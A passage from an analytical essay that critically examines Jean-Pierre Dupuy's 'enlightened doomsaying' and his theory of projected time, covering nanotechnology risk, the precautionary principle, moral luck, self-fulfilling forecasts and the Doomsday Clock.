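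These are good reasons to doubt exact forecasts, but a Bayesian can work with probabilities instead. Suppose a lake will collapse at some level of pollution between 100 and 200 tonnes a year, and we have no reason to favour any level in that range. If it has survived 120 tonnes, 80 tonnes of the range remain, so going up to 130 carries a one-in-eight chance of disaster. We can weigh that chance against the benefits. The estimate also reflects our ignorance of where the threshold is, and ecologists might reduce that ignorance. Similarly, the logic of bubbles rules out a public and certain date for the crash, but people can still put the chance of a crash within the year at 30 per cent.

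Dupuy opens the same talk by citing a probability for a singular event, the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that humanity has no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. He treats this estimate as a serious warning.

However, the Bayesian's probabilities may be of little use. Savage requires only consistency, so two consistent people can give the same catastrophe probabilities of one in ten and one in ten million. With no earlier cases, they may get little evidence that would bring their estimates closer before it is too late. In the lake example, the one-in-eight came from spreading the probability evenly over the range, and somebody else could have spread it differently. So Dupuy is right that a calculation of this sort can look much more solid than it is. But he hasn't shown that the calculation is impossible, or that people who refuse to make it will choose better.

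Dupuy and Grinbaum's climate paper has a better example of uncertainty that research won't remove. When they wrote it, climate models projected warming of anywhere from 1.5 to 6 °C by 2100. About half of that range came from not knowing which policies people would adopt. Those policies depend partly on what people expect the climate to do, so better physics can't remove that half of the uncertainty.

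### The precautionary principle

France adopted the precautionary principle in the Barnier law of 1995. Under this law, a lack of certainty "given the current state of scientific and technological knowledge" does not justify delaying preventive measures when the environment may suffer serious and irreversible harm. The measures must be effective, proportionate to the danger, and economically affordable. In the Stanford talk, Dupuy attributes the same text to the Maastricht treaty. According to Godard's *Quid de la gestion des risques* (2010), France gave the principle constitutional force in March 2005.

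Dupuy and Grinbaum think the precautionary principle is right that the new threats need special treatment, but they find little else to say for it. They ask how we can tell whether damage would be irreversible, or which measures would be proportionate, if we don't know what the damage will be. The principle's phrase about the current state of knowledge also implies that more research will reduce the uncertainty, but research sometimes uncovers complications that leave the decision-maker less certain. In practice, they say, people who apply the principle mostly end up doing a glorified cost-benefit analysis.

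Dupuy and Grinbaum's most ambitious objection to the precautionary principle is that nobody can tell when it applies. It applies when we are uncertain, so to apply it we must know that we are uncertain. A standard axiom of epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge) guarantees this by stating that if I don't know something, I know that I don't know it. But people are often ignorant of their own ignorance. Dupuy compares this to the blind spot in the eye, which we don't notice because the brain covers it up. In such a case nobody can say whether the conditions for precaution hold, and the two conclude that the principle, applied to itself, invalidates itself. The charge probably goes back to the 2002 book, since Delannoy, reviewing it in the journal *Futuribles*, mentions its attack on the principle as "self-contradictory".

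Olivier Godard, an economist who also worked at the École Polytechnique, has a good answer to most of this. In his half of a joint lecture with Patrick Lagadec, published as Godard and Lagadec (2003), *Crises et précaution*, he places precaution between proven risks, which ordinary prevention and insurance can deal with, and plain ignorance, about which the principle "can do nothing". It applies when somebody has put forward a definite hypothesis of harm with some scientific support. Precaution means acting early on such a hypothesis, through anything from monitoring or a tax to a permanent ban. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on how serious the harm might be, how plausible the hypothesis is, how much safety the authorities want, what the measure would cost, and what benefits people would give up.

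This resolves the self-contradiction. A doctor who can treat only the illnesses she has diagnosed is limited in what she can do, but she is not contradicting herself. The same point also partly supports Dupuy, because on Godard's account the precautionary principle cannot help if the danger of NBIC lies in surprises that nobody has thought of.

Godard is harder on Jonas. He takes Jonas's rule to be that we must do nothing that might bring about an apocalypse. To follow it, we have to know which actions might. But Jonas also says that science will never foresee all the remote consequences of technology, so we can't be certain that any action is safe, and the rule would forbid everything and help no one choose. Godard adds that people who count only possible harms, and treat every hypothesis as valid until it is refuted, will always find the least understood technologies the most frightening.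 In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, Godard (2006) extends the criticism to Dupuy and finds that the various kinds of catastrophism are internally inconsistent.

The argument about abstention doesn't directly apply to Dupuy, since he never proposed abstaining and thought a moratorium naive. But he still needs to explain which catastrophes to take seriously, because we can't organise ourselves around all of them.

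The principle has also probably had less influence than both men's arguments suggest. Sainteny (2021), in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance*, finds that French legislators and courts seldom apply it, and that people often invoke it for decisions that have nothing to do with it. He reads it as a demand for rigorous and continuous risk assessment, which is close to Godard's view. Dupuy would take this reading as proof that precaution never moved beyond risk assessment.

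### Moral luck

Dupuy has a different kind of objection, which would stand even if we knew all the probabilities. If two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black and one-third are white, one should bet on black every time, knowing that one will lose about a third of the bets. Drawing a white ball is no reason to think the bet was a mistake.

A man drinks too much at a party, drives home in the rain, brakes late at a red light and skids just past the pedestrian crossing. If the crossing is empty, he is only frightened. If a child is on it, he kills the child, and the law and most people will judge him far more severely, although he drove in exactly the same way. Even a sober driver who did nothing wrong will look back on the evening differently if a child has died. Philosophers call this moral luck. In Bernard Williams's example, a painter called Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Tahiti,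 and only his success or failure as an artist can show whether he was justified.

Dupuy thinks humanity is in Gauguin's position because it has staked its future on technology, and only people who know the outcome will be able to judge that choice. Risk calculation cannot include such a judgement, because it treats the merits of a decision as settled when someone makes it. In *Penser les événements extrêmes* (2010), Dupuy says retrospective judgement is scandalous to any ethics that only weighs costs against benefits.

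However, the driver's luck changes only how much we blame him, not what he should have done. He should have taken a taxi whether or not there was a child on the crossing because, as any risk analyst would say, drink makes accidents more likely. Many philosophers also deny that luck makes him more blameworthy, as opposed to more unfortunate. Gauguin suits Dupuy better, because it is hard to see what Gauguin could have calculated before he left, but the example doesn't tell him whether to go. Dupuy's practical advice, drawn from moral luck, is to make sure our descendants never have to say "too late!" Someone who believes in expected utility can accept that too, since keeping one's options open has a value that one can try to estimate.

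### Reasoning about mere possibilities

Even without useful probabilities, some arguments about what might happen may be better than others. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes this view in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, the issue of *Techné* edited by Baird and Schummer (2004) that includes Dupuy and Grinbaum's paper. Hansson agrees that risk analysis has little to offer on the future of nanotechnology. Engineers developed it for well-defined dangers, such as a bomb going off by accident. He uses the term "great uncertainty" for cases like future technologies, where we may not even know what the options are or what could follow from them.

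People then tend to argue from mere possibility that we should stop the technology because it could lead to something terrible. Hansson thinks such arguments are sometimes sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, it is enough to tell him that it might be loaded. But one can invent a disaster for any action, since almost anything might start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests.

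One test of a feared effect is to look for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. Robots the size of insects might carry out attacks, but they might also gather intelligence that prevents a war. The other test is to ask whether the bad result is just as likely without the technology. Hansson uses this test against the "nano divide", the fear that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor. Any useful new technology might do that, including whatever we would fund instead, so the fear is no special reason to oppose nanotechnology. This somewhat weakens Dupuy's list of effects on power.

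Dupuy's main fear, of engineers who aim to be surprised, does better. If his diagnosis is right, the danger is specific to the programme and passes the test of alternative causes. But the evidence for the diagnosis was thin outside biology and computing, which weakens the claim that the danger is specific to the programme. The test of opposite effects is harder for him to pass, because a self-organising technology might also prevent some other catastrophe. In the Stanford talk, he says that nanotechnology may well make it possible to harness solar energy.

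Hansson's tests also offer a way to avoid Godard's objection to Jonas. We can't be certain that any action is harmless, but we can have much better reasons to worry about some actions than others. These differences let us pick out a few catastrophes for special attention without forbidding everything.

### Nanoparticles

Researchers have used the ordinary methods to test whether nanoparticles are toxic. Senjen and Hansen cite a hazard and risk assessment of a diesel additive containing cerium oxide nanoparticles. They also cite a 2008 pilot study in which toxicologists put carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice and saw damage like that from asbestos.

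Toxicity meets all of Dupuy's conditions for applying risk assessment. Disease is plainly a harm, experiments give some idea of its likelihood, and researchers can identify the exposed workers and consumers. So these studies don't refute him, and he and Grinbaum had already set toxicity aside as a separate problem. Senjen and Hansen argue that chemical risk assessment has limits even when applied to nanomaterials, but research can fill gaps in particle toxicology, so those gaps don't support Dupuy's claim about objective uncertainty either.

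Dupuy and Grinbaum write that none of the existing tools suits "the situation that we are facing now". That was untrue for nanomaterials, which were most of the nanotechnology that existed when they wrote. If their claim holds at all, it holds only for the programme's larger ambitions.

Some effects other than toxicity can also be assessed without a new theory of time. Patenaude and colleagues point out that even a toxicological assessment contains value judgements, because somebody has to decide how much harm is acceptable and in return for what. They built a framework that makes these judgements explicit and covers a product's effects on society as well as on health, and they tried it on a shoe sole with a built-in pressure sensor for people with diabetes. The framework can't be applied to a change of civilisation, because it assesses one application at a time and needs something definite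 to assess.

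## Announcing a catastrophe in order to prevent it

Dupuy thinks societies fail to act against a danger mainly because they don't believe what they already know, whereas people who defend the precautionary principle usually assume that societies know too little. Henri Bergson recalled that before August 1914 war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that he felt a kind of admiration at how easily it became real. In a later essay, Dupuy turns to Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Levi quoted an old German adage that things that are not morally possible cannot exist.

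Dupuy and Grinbaum attribute this disbelief to the way people make decisions. People rely on experience, and they have no experience of a new kind of catastrophe, so they do nothing if they have that option. Dupuy and Grinbaum also cite David Fleming, an English researcher who concluded that a community tends to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. They acknowledge that some people do see a disaster coming and adjust.

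These examples show that people can know something without believing it, but they do not show that this explains most inaction. A minister can fully believe that a flood is coming and still not strengthen the dykes, because the government would have to pay for the work before the election and the flood would come only afterwards.

Dupuy finds a way past disbelief in a parable by the German philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, goes into the city in sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning a child or a wife may wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that many people have, and that the dead are the people in the crowd. They ask when it happened, and he says, "Tomorrow." He explains that he has come to mourn them today because nobody will be left to mourn the day after tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to Noah's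 workshop and offers to help build an ark, "so that it may become false". A roofer joins them later.

### Occurring time and projected time

Noah gets help by speaking of the future as if it had already happened. To explain this, Dupuy and Grinbaum distinguish three ways of anticipating a society's future. Forecasters treat the society like a physical system, which works when the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as with an eclipse. Scenario writers, who follow the approach that Gaston Berger named *Prospective* in the 1950s, map out several possible futures that depend on what people decide. Prophets, in their secular sense of the word, announce a single future and allow for the effect of announcing it. One example is an economist who publishes a growth forecast knowing that firms will read it before they invest.

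Scenarios belong to occurring time, the ordinary picture in which the past is fixed and the future branches. Prophecy belongs to projected time, a loop in which people expect a certain future, react to it, and bring it about by reacting. While they reason this way, they hold the future fixed, so it would have been the same if they had acted differently, even though their actions cause it.

That sounds contradictory because we normally think that if our actions cause something, different actions could have changed it. Dupuy separates these two ideas. Shores (2022), writing in Ankara, illustrates this in *Diabolical Diagramming* by noting that if he were in New York now, he would have to have been in or near New York a second ago, even though his present position does not cause his past one. In projected time, people reason from the future to the present in the same way.

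According to Shores, Dupuy doesn't claim that this picture is true and asks only that a metaphysics be consistent and useful. But Dupuy does claim that people are wrong to infer from their free will that the future isn't real. He is right about that, but his argument also needs the future to be fixed, and a real future need not be fixed in his sense. There may already be a fact about whether John will pay his debt tomorrow, and it may also be true that this fact would be different if he chose otherwise.

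Dupuy first worked out these ideas partly through Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing when a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of your choice. He later developed a formal version for game theory with the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny. His best practical example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The economist Roger Guesnerie described how the planners used research and consultation to find an image of the future that people would want and that was credible enough to make them bring it about.

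### The fixed point

A forecast is a fixed point if it still comes true after people have heard it and reacted. To take an invented example, not one of Dupuy's, suppose the radio announces that x cars will use a road this evening. The higher the number, the more drivers stay away, so 1,200 − 0.5x cars come. If the radio announces 1,000, only 700 come, and if it announces 400, 1,000 come. The forecast comes true only if x = 1,200 − 0.5x, which gives x = 800.

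The forecaster can work this out only by knowing how drivers react. Nobody knows how a whole society will respond to a new technology, and Dupuy and Grinbaum themselves argue that an observer inside a system can never have full information about it. A true forecast may also be the wrong one to make. If the road jams above 700 cars, the forecaster can keep it clear only by announcing at least 1,000, and that forecast will turn out to be false.

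Dupuy classifies such cases in two different ways. In his Stanford talk, he lists traffic predictions among the everyday prophecies of projected time. But in a note to the same talk, he uses traffic warnings to illustrate ordinary prevention, in which the speaker wants drivers to stay away and the forecast need not come true.

Prophecies of doom are harder because they may have no fixed point. Suppose people prevent a catastrophe if forecasters announce it, but carry on and let it happen if forecasters say that nothing is coming. Then neither forecast comes true. Dupuy compares this to the story of the killer judge, who executes people because they are destined to commit crimes, which they then never commit. Shores reports another of Dupuy's examples, the prophet Jonah. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah fled from his mission because he foresaw that Nineveh would repent and be spared, which would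 make him a false prophet.

In occurring time, a warning can prevent the disaster it announces without paradox. The warning describes what would have happened if nobody had acted, and it remains true that the disaster could have happened. In projected time, however, whatever never happens was never possible. Dupuy therefore accepts that prudence in projected time "can never take the form of prevention", even though he adopted this theory of time to make people prevent catastrophes.

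### A weight that is not a probability

Dupuy and Grinbaum answer that the catastrophe must keep a place in the future with a "vanishing, but non-zero weight". People then live with it as inevitable, which is why it doesn't occur. The two insist that this weight is not the objective probability of the catastrophe and has nothing to do with how often such catastrophes happen.

In the Stanford talk, Dupuy reaches the same result by adding a few words to the planners' formula. People should form an image of the future repulsive and credible enough to make them block it, "barring an accident". But here he does call the weight a probability, ε. He says deterrence works with probability 1 − ε because it has a probability ε of failing. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe to deter anyone. He denies that the accident and its absence are two branches of a tree, and compares them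 to the superposed states of quantum mechanics.

The talk is about deterrence in general. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, traces the argument in Dupuy's 2002 book to debates about nuclear deterrence, especially to the strategist Bernard Brodie. On this view, nuclear deterrence works so well because nobody can be sure that it will work. An accident is always possible, so everyone does all they can to avoid one. This is plausible, but the argument works just as well in occurring time, where leaders who think an accident is possible already have a reason to be careful.

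If the weight is an ordinary probability, the paradox has a simple solution. Suppose the chance of disaster is 90 per cent when nobody expects it, and falls by one percentage point for every point of risk that forecasters announce. If they announce a risk of 45 per cent, the real risk will also be 45 per cent. To get the tiny weight that Dupuy wants, an announced risk of 1 per cent would have to frighten people enough to cut the real risk from 90 per cent to 1. People who reacted that strongly to a small risk would hardly have the disbelief that Dupuy set out to overcome.

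The comparison with quantum mechanics doesn't help much. Physicists give their probabilities meaning by repeating experiments, which nobody can do with Dupuy's singular catastrophes. Perhaps the weight stands for a resolve never to regard the danger as over. That would be sensible advice, but it would work even if nothing were "inscribed" in the future, because it depends on what people believe, and a false belief can frighten them as effectively as a true one.

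Gillouard doubts that the superposition removes the problem it was meant to solve. If people can put off the catastrophe indefinitely, they will again imagine a future with it and a future without it, and can again hope for the better one. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Pierre-Henri Castel also finds the reasoning too sophisticated to convince anyone. He simply asserts that the end is certain, and that he is closer in time to the last human being than to Christopher Columbus.

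Dupuy refuses to go that far, and he accuses the French "collapsologists" Pablo Servigne and Raphaël Stevens of treating the collapse of industrial civilisation as a scientific certainty, which would leave people with only a paralysing fatalism. Declerck and Macraigne (2025), in *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, argue that the dispute rests on a misunderstanding and is largely unfounded. Gillouard quotes a passage that supports them, in which Servigne and Stevens write that the collapse is certain, but that by saying so they have opened the possibility of avoiding catastrophic consequences. This is close to Dupuy's own idea. Declerck and Macraigne propose an alternative based on Berger's *Prospective*, the tradition that Dupuy and Grinbaum wanted to leave behind.

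### Ongoing normative assessment

Dupuy and Grinbaum turn these ideas into a procedure they call ongoing normative assessment. People use research, public deliberation and any other means to form a credible image of the future that is either desirable enough to pursue or repulsive enough to block. They keep revising this image because they are part of the system they are describing, and every announcement changes that system. They also revise their norms, because later generations will judge today's choices by what they know by then.

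The image of the future can't be so rosy that nobody believes it, or show irreparable ruin, which makes people freeze. It has to be announced late enough for people to make out what the future will look like, but early enough for them to change it. Dupuy and Grinbaum don't say how to find this balance, or who chooses the image when people disagree. They want everyone to take part in the course of their usual work, from the individual scientist and the research group to "the whole of the informed society".

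Dupuy and Grinbaum's example of the procedure in use comes from counter-terrorism, not nanotechnology. In March 2004 Sir John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, said it was inevitable that some terrorist attack would get through, and that his job was to make sure it didn't. In July 2005 suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Dupuy and Grinbaum could call this the accident they had allowed for, but they could also have credited the method if there had been no attack, so it is hard to see what would count as its failure.

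Dupuy's own requests in the *Annales des Mines* in 2004 were more concrete. He wanted permanent monitoring that was as interdisciplinary as nanoscience itself. He asked scientists and society to share responsibility for decisions, and objected to scientists who hide behind the neutrality of science. He also wanted students to learn to reflect on science as part of learning it, because specialised training produces "scholars with blinkers". These proposals are reasonable, and a government could adopt all of them without accepting his ideas about loops in time.

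### Whether the announcement moves anyone

Dupuy admits that a doomsayer loses whether or not the disaster comes. If it does, nobody is grateful for the warning, and some may blame the person who gave it. If it doesn't, people laugh, although the warning may have prevented it. Hans Jonas called such mockery the height of injustice and said of the alarmists, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." A good warning that people heeded can look the same afterwards as a false alarm. Continual assessment makes this worse, because each year without a disaster gives the public another reason to stop listening.

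Dupuy's method requires people to coordinate around a shared image of the future, but Shores worries that the powerful companies and politicians who profit from fossil fuels have strong reasons not to join in. Realising this may discourage everyone else. Shores cites the writer Douglas Rushkoff, whom five wealthy men invited to talk about the future of technology. One was building a bunker, and they spent an hour discussing how to control their guards after society had collapsed. The men seem to have believed in the catastrophe quite firmly, and they used that belief to plan their escape. Shores prefers a view drawn from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, in which many futures stay open and weaker groups have a reason to fight for the better ones.

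He also asks why people shouldn't focus on a future without the catastrophe. That is a good question, because an image of a desirable future can be self-fulfilling, as the French planners hoped, and doesn't need a mysterious weight. Dupuy would probably answer that such an image would reassure people who ought to be afraid.

Gillouard objects that enlightened doomsaying suits sudden disasters that a mistake could set off, such as a nuclear accident, but not gradual ones like global warming. Those result from countless everyday activities, so there is no single mistake to postpone. The objection applies to NBIC because most of the effects that Dupuy thinks more important than risks are also gradual. For example, no accident will mark the point when people stop distinguishing living things from artefacts. Of Dupuy's fears, only the runaway artefact fits the method well.

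The sociologist Francis Chateauraynaud thinks that Dupuy's announcements help the programme he is warning against. *Nanosciences et technoprophéties* (Chateauraynaud, 2006) used software to sort more than 800 French texts about nanotechnology by the kinds of words in them. Dupuy used words like "inevitable" far more than the other authors did. Chateauraynaud objects that Dupuy relied on declarations by promoters trying to win over scientists, politicians and investors, without examining what laboratories were achieving. He quotes a 2002 text in which Dupuy says that technologies that mostly did not exist yet would almost certainly exist soon.

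The objection is awkward for Dupuy on his own theory, though a word count can't settle whether he was wrong. If confident announcements help bring about what they describe, a philosopher who tells funders that the technology is inevitable helps its promoters. He needs people to believe the technology is coming so that they will fear its consequences, but some may act only on the belief that it is coming.

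### The Doomsday Clock and ordinary warnings

In *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, Defilippi (2021) thinks the Doomsday Clock is already a successful example of enlightened doomsaying. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that scientists from the American atomic bomb project helped start, has published the clock since 1947. Midnight stands for the end of civilisation. The artist Martyl Langsdorf first set the clock at seven minutes to midnight, mostly because it looked right. The magazine's scientists moved it to two minutes in 1953 after thermonuclear tests, back to seventeen in 1991 after an arms treaty, and to 100 seconds in January 2020.

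Defilippi gives three reasons for his reading. The clock gives people a picture of dangers they know about but can't imagine. It combines expert judgement with fear, as the *Bulletin*'s co-founder Eugene Rabinowitch wanted when he spoke of the need to "frighten men into rationality". And it makes people look at the present from the standpoint of the end. He cites imitations, such as the climate countdown that artists put up in Manhattan in 2020, as evidence of the clock's success. They show that the symbol has spread, but not that it has prevented anything. Defilippi also worries that governments could use a countdown to justify giving up individual freedoms for the sake of survival.

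The clock is also a poor example of a fixed future, because its hands can move back. "Turn Back the Clock" was one of the *Bulletin*'s slogans. The clock works like an ordinary conditional warning that the end will come closer unless governments change course. Such warnings involve no paradox, since "The dam will break unless we repair it" is still true after the repair.

Dupuy replies that people hear the "unless" and relax. Scientists warned about global warming for more than a quarter of a century, he says, and were ignored. But he has no evidence that an unconditional prophecy would have worked better, and the parable of Noah doesn't provide any. The carpenter offers his help so that the prophecy "may become false", which means he has understood it as a conditional warning. He is moved by a man in mourning who speaks of him as already dead, but a conditional warning can be just as vivid.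 Fleming's principle, which Dupuy cites in his own support, also counts against him. If communities recognise a danger mainly when they can see a way out of it, leaving out the "unless" makes the danger harder to believe.
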